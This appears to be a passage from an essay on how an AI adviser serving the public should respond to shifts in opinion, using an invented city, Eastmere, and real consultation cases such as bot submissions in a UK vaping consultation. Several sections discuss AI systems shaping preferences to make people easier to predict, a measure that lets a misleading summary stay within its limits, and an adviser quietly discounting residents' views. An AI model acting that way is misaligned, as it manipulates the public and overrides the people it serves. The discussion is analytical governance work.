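| Sunstein | Counts, but may leave adaptive preferences in place | Depends on the conditions in which newcomers grew up | Depends on the conditions behind people's loyalty | Suspect if injustice left people with false beliefs |
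| Fishkin | Counts if it survives questioning | Counts, since the sample includes new adults | Counts if it survives discussion | Should disappear once people learn the truth |
| Disch | Counts | Counts | Counts, as a normal part of representation | Suspect if people cannot contest it |
| Ammann | Counts | Depends on how newcomers formed their values | A matter of degree | Does not count |

Ammann is particularly worried about systems that predict what people want, because they can become more accurate either by learning more about people or by making people easier to predict. An adviser scored on forecasting Eastmere's opinions might do better if those opinions became simpler, and this could happen without anyone intending it. A reply published with her essay objects that many recommender systems look only at the next click and may make people less predictable. It adds that the underlying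 problem would remain even if every company were benevolent, because nobody can yet specify exactly which changes are legitimate. The reply proposes judging an AI by the preferences people would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues include this among their eight objectives, but object that it gives up the possibility of an AI helping people improve on the views they would have reached anyway.

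In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran turn the comparison into numerical limits. At each time t, they measure the distance between people's expected preferences under the AI and under a baseline:

gap(t) = distance between preferences with the AI and preferences under the baseline

The gap must stay below a cap at all times, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget. The cap is meant to prevent sudden shifts, and the budget limits cumulative influence.

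Suppose Eastmere surveys its residents ten times, and the adviser has a cap of 10 points and a budget of 18. An accurate summary of the air-quality report raises support by 2 points in all ten surveys, which uses 20 points and exceeds the budget. A misleading summary raises support by 8 points in two surveys before the effect wears off, which uses 16 points and stays within both limits. Taken alone, the budget therefore penalises accurate information with a lasting effect more than deception with a temporary one.

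Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule that would block the misleading summary, since it forbids an AI to increase the factual errors on which people base their preferences. The accurate summary would be allowed only under a different baseline. They allow for this, suggesting that the right comparison for an educational AI might be a human tutor. If Eastmere's baseline were a competent official who explained the same report, the accurate summary would create no gap. But then most of the moral judgment goes into choosing the baseline. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, which is close to Sunstein's objection.

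These limits apply to the adviser's own influence. They don't tell it whether to count changes that the mayor or the camera firm caused.

### Standards for the adviser's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are evidence of what people value, but the wrong target for an AI. They argue that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers measures enjoyment but doesn't show whether the AI should be allowed to write the stories. A fair standard might give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, a resident who says she supports the charge may mean that it would suit her or that it would be right for the city, and the percentage in support doesn't distinguish the two.

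On this view, Eastmere's adviser is more like a civil servant than a tool for calculating what the public wants. Its standards might require it to report all four figures in the opening table and explain the differences. The council would then choose and be accountable for its choice.

Agreement on standards is itself an expressed preference, so the camera firm could campaign on that too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. Where no agreement exists, they would let an AI follow rules that people would hypothetically accept. This suggestion is weaker because someone again has to guess what people would want. A better defence is for the city to settle the rules before anyone knows which side they will help, because the firm then has much less reason to rig them.

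### Who judges where an opinion came from

Any filter gives power to the person or system that applies it. Suppose Eastmere's council dislikes the charge, and its adviser reports 46% support after excluding 4% of residents as deceived and 3% as followers of the mayor. The adviser has turned a majority into a minority by judging why people hold their views, using evidence that rarely distinguishes the effect of a cue from the effect of information. Its errors may also be biased in one direction, since people readily see manipulation behind opinions they dislike.

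Better experts would not remove the objection. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether questions about values have correct answers. Experts therefore can't justify imposing values by showing that they are right, as they could if they knew for certain which values were right. Democratic approaches try to supply the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this always succeeds, and lean towards combining expert judgment with public participation and institutional safeguards.

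Two works make the objection specific to AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes good performance from authorisation. A system can improve people's lives and still lack legitimacy if they don't accept its right to govern them. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), even a technically correct decision loses legitimacy if people have no due process for challenging it. Eastmere's adviser could therefore be correct about all 7 points and still have no right to delete them.

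Defenders of filtering can answer that citizens often accept limits on their own preferences. Goodin suggests that people tolerate constitutional rights partly because the rules that frustrate their wishes also restrain everyone else's. A majority could repeal such rules but seldom tries. A filter that residents adopted in advance, and can inspect and abolish, is therefore much less objectionable than one that an official or an AI company installed quietly. This argument supports published rules about false claims or hidden sponsors, but not an adviser's private judgment about why a particular resident agrees with the mayor.

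Refusing to filter also has a serious drawback, because it rewards whoever manipulates best. The firm's invented figures raised support from 49% to 53%. If the adviser only counts current answers, the firm wins its contract and the next bidder has a reason to lie too. Equal counting then defeats its own purpose, because although each resident still has one voice, the firm has in effect acquired the voices of 4% of the city.

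Supporters of equal counting can reply that opponents are free to expose the lie. They can also point out that the effect of AI persuasion largely fades within months, so a later survey might exclude most of the firm's gain without anyone having to judge how residents formed their views. But the firm can repeat its campaign, opponents can't answer messages they never see, and a ten-year contract for cameras will remain in force after the lie's effect has faded.

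Both objections are much weaker if the adviser challenges the false claim without discounting the residents' answers. It can publish the true figures, ask the question again, and count every reply. Some people will still support the charge after learning that the firm lied to them, and the adviser then has no better reason to overrule them than to overrule anyone else in Eastmere.

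## How an AI serving the public should respond to each cause

Developers and governments have built systems that take in public preferences, some to set rules for an AI and others to sort what citizens write. The three best-documented systems collect opinions in different ways, but none has a procedure for working out why opinions changed.

### Current systems that take public input

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for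 training a language model on such input. The project measured opinion only once, so it could not have detected a shift, and a vote for a rule doesn't show why the person supported it.

OpenAI also collected reasons for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Its rankings matched participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI decided which to adopt.

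OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its methods don't yet capture how principles shift over time. Still, the written explanations would be a good starting point for diagnosing any shift if the company gave the same people the same prompts again.

The British government's Consult tool deals with a different problem, the volume of text that consultations produce. The government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool. A language model suggests themes for each question, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns every response to one or more themes. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) describes a waiting list for access and a full rollout planned for 2027.

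In a test on a consultation about disability benefits, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers checking the same response agreed completely 65% of the time. The 73% probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because reviewers saw its answer first and spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. In an earlier, smaller test, people had to identify the themes themselves. DSIT, the British technology ministry, found that the AI matched a senior adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for two other officials.

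Both tests measured how well the tool sorts what people wrote, but not whether the respondents were real. A consultation also normally collects responses only once, and only from people who choose to write.

The responses proposed below for each cause are therefore inferred from the evidence and theories already discussed, and are not descriptions of what any of these systems does. Nobody has tested the responses as a set.

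### Artefacts: correct the measure

If an apparent shift came from the sample or the question, the adviser should correct the figure and leave the policy unchanged. It should run the same checks on every survey, including those that show no change. If it checks only surprising results, it will miss errors in the results it expected, and its estimates of public opinion will be biased towards what it already believed.

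AI adds a new kind of artefact, because software that sorts comments is itself a measuring instrument. DSIT reports that Consult's model matched the senior adviser about 85% of the time on whether a response was for or against a proposal, which was about as good as the human labellers. Imagine that 40% of Eastmere's comments support the charge this year, as they did last year. Last year's model classified them all correctly, but this year's version labels 15% of the opposing comments as supportive, perhaps because it misses sarcasm. Measured support is then

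40 + 0.15 × 60 = 49%

The council would see a 9-point rise that never happened. Running the new version on last year's comments would reveal the error, since it would also produce 49% for those. This check takes very little effort, and an adviser should run it every time its developer updates the model.

If a pollster won't release the data needed for a correction, the adviser should report that it doesn't know whether opinion moved.

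### Forgeries: remove the items, keep the side

The British government received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials attributed 90,835 of them to bots and analysed the other 27,921. According to a study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes if every response had been counted, but 79.6% supported them once the bots were excluded. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that no earlier peer-reviewed study had documented bots distorting an official health consultation on such a scale.

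More than 99.9% of the bot responses opposed the restrictions, but officials removed them because of how they were submitted. The answers did not fit the path a person takes through the form, many were duplicates, and they came at high speed from a few network addresses. None of those tests depends on the opinion expressed, so officials still counted the real opponents.

Eastmere's adviser should do the same. If it finds 4,000 forgeries among 5,000 comments supporting the charge, the remaining 1,000 supporters should count as much as they did before. Treating them as suspect too would punish people for a fraud they had no part in, and would give opponents of the charge a reason to forge clumsy comments in favour of it.

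Before a consultation opens, the council has to decide what evidence to collect. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) quotes an Irish government department that could not identify any responses to a consultation as fraudulent because it had not collected identifying information. Duplicates from real people are easier to deal with. In the Scottish Government's *Vaping products*, analysts found that five people had sent 12 duplicate submissions between them, and kept only the latest from each. That rule keeps each person's most recent view without requiring any judgment about content.

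The British officials also set aside the views of some real people. The consultation required everyone to disclose links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents did. The government summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding policy, citing an international treaty that obliges it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. It stated this rule openly, but the rule relies on self-declaration, so respondents could avoid being excluded by concealing their links. If employees of the camera firm live in Eastmere, the adviser would do better to count them as residents and publish their declared interest beside their arguments.

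### Cohort replacement: follow the present population

The people who live in Eastmere now will pay the charge and breathe the air, so the adviser should follow their preferences even if nobody has changed their mind. The adviser needs up-to-date population figures to do this, because weighting each new survey to match a ten-year-old census would give too much weight to groups that have since shrunk.

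The same principle applies to older residents, who should count equally for as long as they are part of the population. An adviser that can forecast turnover should not act early on the majority it expects in 2040, because that would amount to discounting people who are likely to die sooner. A new majority also does not cancel promises the city made to particular people, such as an exemption that a disabled driver relied on when she bought her home.

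Changes in what AI systems can do are a much better reason than population turnover to repeat an exercise like Anthropic's. People who chose rules for a chatbot may want different rules for an AI that acts on their behalf. Turnover is a weak reason because, if about 1.6% of American adults are replaced each year, fewer than 5% of today's adults were too young to take part in 2023.

### New information: separate goals from means

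A parent who starts supporting the charge after reading the air-quality report may still want clean air for her child, as she did before, and have changed only her view of how to get it. Another resident may have decided, after his daughter developed asthma, that clean air matters more to him than cheap driving. Both now support the charge, but the adviser should respond to them differently.

Two extra survey questions would help to distinguish these causes. One would ask residents how they weigh clean air against the cost of driving, and the other would ask how much they think the charge would reduce pollution. If only the answers to the second question have changed, the city's goals are the same and the charge is one of several ways to meet them. The adviser could then look for a cheaper way, such as moving a school's entrance to a quieter street. If a trial showed that the charge did not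 reduce pollution, the adviser would have good reason to expect support to fall and to survey residents again.

The adviser also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. Suppose it starts by thinking it as likely as not that the charge would reduce pollution outside schools. The city then publishes measurements that are three times as likely if the charge would work as if it wouldn't, which raises the adviser's estimate to 75%. Residents read the same measurements, and support rises. If the adviser treats their change of mind as further evidence, twice as likely if the charge would work, its estimate climbs to 86%:

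odds of 1 to 1 × 3 = 3 to 1, or 75%
odds of 3 to 1 × 2 = 6 to 1, or 86%

The second step is a mistake because the residents were reacting to a fact the adviser had already used. Their support still counts fully as support, but it isn't new evidence about pollution.

Residents may also know something the adviser doesn't. For example, if delivery drivers turn against the charge because the free route around the centre floods every winter, the adviser should revise its estimate of the scheme's cost. So it needs to ask people what they learned as well as what they now think.

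### Elite cues: count the opinion and check that it lasts

Someone with two jobs may sensibly leave the details of a traffic scheme to a politician she has trusted for years, much as she leaves her boiler to a plumber. The adviser should count her opinion in full. Some residents who oppose the charge are delegating in the same way, to their own party, so an adviser that discounted only the mayor's followers would be taking sides.

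The adviser can reasonably check whether the support lasts. It could interview the same residents again after three months and after six, and recommend that the council sign nothing long-term until the six-month answers are in. It should not assume that opinion based on a cue is short-lived, because Danish government voters' support for shorter unemployment benefits held up for at least a year and a half after their parties reversed position.

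Delegation also has limits. If the mayor endorsed a £5 charge and the council later proposes £10, her endorsement doesn't show that her voters accept the higher charge, so the adviser should ask them again.

Another difficulty is that the mayor may control the adviser. She endorses the charge, her voters follow, the adviser reports that the public wants it, and she cites the adviser as independent confirmation. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The adviser can make it visible by reporting when each group's opinion changed and what the mayor had said by then.

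### Manipulation: inform people and ask again

When deception has changed people's minds, the adviser should try to undo the deception and leave the judgment to the people it misled. For the camera firm's invented figures, it could proceed as follows:

1. Publish the false claim, the evidence against it, the correct figures and the name of the sponsor, and give the firm a chance to reply.
2. Send the correction through the channels that carried the original claim, so that it reaches the people who saw it.
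3. Advise the council to delay anything it can't undo, such as a ten-year contract for cameras.
4. After a few weeks, put the original question to a new random sample and count every answer.

If support is then 49%, there is no longer a majority. If it is 52%, the council should treat it like any other majority.

Critics could fairly object that repeating a question after exposing a deception resembles a government repeating a referendum until voters give the answer it wants. To reduce this danger, the adviser should repeat the question only in response to published evidence of deception, never because of the result, and only once for each deception it exposes. A correction can also be slanted, so someone other than the adviser should approve its wording.

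The council can also penalize a firm for deceiving residents without discounting the residents' answers, which would penalize the people who were deceived. It can bar the firm from bidding for the contract, so that the firm gains nothing from the support it created.

### Shifts that the AI itself caused

An adviser that summarises the scheme for residents and then surveys them is partly measuring its own influence. To find out how much, it needs a comparison group it hasn't influenced. It has to set that group aside before sharing the summary, because no such group will exist once every resident has read it.

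Eastmere could assign 1,000 residents at random to each of three groups and get results like these:

| What the group received | Support for the charge |
|---|---|
| The original documents | 47% |
| The documents and an official's summary | 52% |
| The documents and the adviser's summary | 55% |

The adviser's summary raised support by 8 points, with a margin of error of 4.4. About 5 of those points seem to come from having any competent summary, since most people don't read a long technical report. The other 3 may come from something particular to the adviser's version, such as the order of its arguments. Chance could also explain a 3-point difference, and reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take more than 2,100 people in each group.

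The adviser should report all three figures and should not present the 55% as a mandate. The 52% is a better estimate of what residents think once someone has explained the scheme to them, although the official's summary could also be slanted. The comparison groups lose little, because they have the same documents and can read the adviser's summary after the survey. Because residents talk to each other, assigning whole districts to each group would give a cleaner comparison, as it would for AI that edits people's posts.

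OpenAI's study has a milder version of this problem. A person who uses a chatbot every day may rank a reply highly because its style is familiar, and the company would then be measuring preferences that its own products had created. Comparing heavy users with light ones would give only a hint, because people who liked the style from the start probably use chatbots more.

The adviser's recommendations also influence opinion once the council adopts them, through the thermostatic response, which is another reason to move in small steps.

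### Acting when the cause is uncertain

The adviser will often have to recommend something before it knows why opinion moved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that manipulation produced the majority for the charge and that residents would reject the charge if they knew the truth. Waiting a month would reveal the cause. If the shift is genuine, the delay costs 1, in whatever unit the council uses for harm. If it isn't, the delay costs nothing, but acting at once would be a mistake. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is simple:

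expected cost of waiting = chance that the shift is genuine × cost of delay
expected cost of acting = chance of manipulation × cost of acting wrongly

| | Hard to reverse (a mistake costs 20) | Easy to reverse (a mistake costs 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a month | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Act now | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Better choice | Wait | Act |

The evidence is the same in both columns, so the decision depends on how hard the step is to undo. With these figures, waiting is better for the hard-to-reverse step whenever the chance of manipulation is above about 5% (1 in 21). For the reversible step, the chance must exceed 33%. The adviser therefore only has to judge whether the chance is above or below the relevant threshold, not estimate it precisely.

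The same policy can have entries in both columns. A ten-year camera contract belongs in the first, and a six-month trial with hired cameras belongs in the second. If the adviser recommends starting the trial now and postponing the contract, residents who really want the charge get it without delay, and the city can still back out.

A month's inquiry may not reveal the cause, and the less likely it is to do so, the weaker the case for waiting. If the inquiry can miss manipulation, and the council goes ahead when it does, the expected loss from waiting is 0.9 + 2 × (1 − r), where r is the chance that the inquiry would expose any manipulation that had occurred. Waiting is then better than acting at once only if r is above 45%, so an adviser with no plan for finding out more has no good reason to recommend delay.

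An inquiry that finds no manipulation should lower the adviser's estimate that any occurred. If the inquiry had an 80% chance of exposing manipulation, the probability falls from 10% to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). That is below the 5% threshold, so the council should now act. Without such a threshold, opponents could block any popular policy indefinitely by repeatedly alleging new manipulation.

The 10% must be the chance that residents were deceived and would reject the charge if they knew the truth, because not every deception changes the outcome. If manipulation is 10% likely but would have decided the majority only half the time, the relevant chance is 5%. Acting then has an expected loss of 1 and waiting 0.95, which is close to a tie.

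People with different values would assign different figures to these harms. The parent of a child with asthma would put the harm from a month's delay far above 1, and a driver on a low wage might put the harm from a wrongly imposed charge far above 2. The council, not the adviser, should set the figures and publish them before it sees the survey. It should also apply them equally to rises and falls in support for the charge. Delay favours existing policy, so a council that investigated every rise but no fall would be using caution to keep the charge out.

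### Who should have the power to diagnose

In 2025 David Seymour, a New Zealand minister, said that "bots" had created 99.5% of the submissions on a regulation bill he was promoting. RNZ's *ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'* (2025) reports that the government had received about 23,000 submissions, of which 88% opposed the proposals and 0.33% fully or partly supported them. If the claim were true, about 115 valid submissions would remain, not many more than the 76 or so that expressed support.

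Seymour gave no evidence. He later said he had meant online campaigns that generate unrepresentative samples (RNZ, *The David Seymour ‘bots’ debate*, 2025). When a member of the public asked his ministry for any information behind the figure, the ministry replied that none existed (Ministry for Regulation, *Official information request*, 2025). The ministry had counted all 22,821 submissions, many of which followed shared templates.

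He was right that people who send submissions don't represent the public. That is a good reason to commission a survey, but not to call real people fake. His claim was easy to challenge because he made it in an interview, and anyone could ask for the evidence. If an AI adviser had quietly labelled the same submissions as inauthentic, with a confidence score beside each one, the public might never have known to challenge the labels. Four safeguards would make such misuse harder.

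Before a consultation opens, Eastmere's council should publish what will count as forgery or deception and how it will respond, and it should apply these rules to all sides. Afterwards it should report how many comments it removed from each side. Software can't choose these rules for the council. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes research by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who tried four ways of using language models to analyse 63 United Nations documents. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods and concluded that people have to decide.

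In the British vaping case, the health department did not publish enough evidence for others to check its bot count. When Maani and Gilmore asked for the underlying data, the department withheld the metadata, so they could not verify the classification. Secrecy has some justification, because publishing detailed detection methods would help future forgers and metadata can identify people. An independent auditor could examine the material in confidence and publish an estimate of how often the method flags genuine responses.

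**Appeal.** According to DSIT's record of Consult, the tool makes no decisions, "so no appeals process exists". That is reasonable for a tool that suggests themes for officials to check, but not for one that marks comments as forged, because a flagged comment that nobody rereads is in effect excluded. If such a tool wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 genuine comments and nobody reread them, 1,000 would be excluded. The adviser should notify everyone whose comment it flags and restore the comment if they confirm they sent it. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* similarly proposes that findings from AI-assisted listening in general should be traceable to the underlying evidence and open to challenge by the people they represent.

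Campaigns also need a way to appeal, because people disagree about how to treat template submissions. David Wilson, Clerk of New Zealand's House of Representatives, told RNZ that they are legitimate, and that committee staff would probably group identical ones and tell members how many there were. Jordan Williams of the Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group, called it undemocratic to treat similar submissions as identical. The Labour MP Duncan Webb said that among repetitive submissions he would come across one that changed how he thought about the problem.

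Grouping template submissions is fair if each one is still counted and someone still checks for original additions. The ministry counted everyone, but it drew its detailed analysis of people's reasons mainly from organisations and from submissions of more than 10,000 characters, which made up about 4% of the total. A resident who added one original paragraph to a template had little chance of influencing that analysis. Finding such paragraphs is a good use of an AI tool and doesn't require judging anyone's authenticity.

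The AI adviser should present its diagnosis with the figures before and after any correction, and people whom residents can remove from office should decide what to do. But a council that wants to introduce a charge should not rule on whether the comments against it are genuine. An independent official, such as the one who runs the city's elections, could rule on that, and the council could then decide on the policy. If the council rejects the official's findings, it should have to do so in a public vote, so that residents know whom to blame if the council was wrong.
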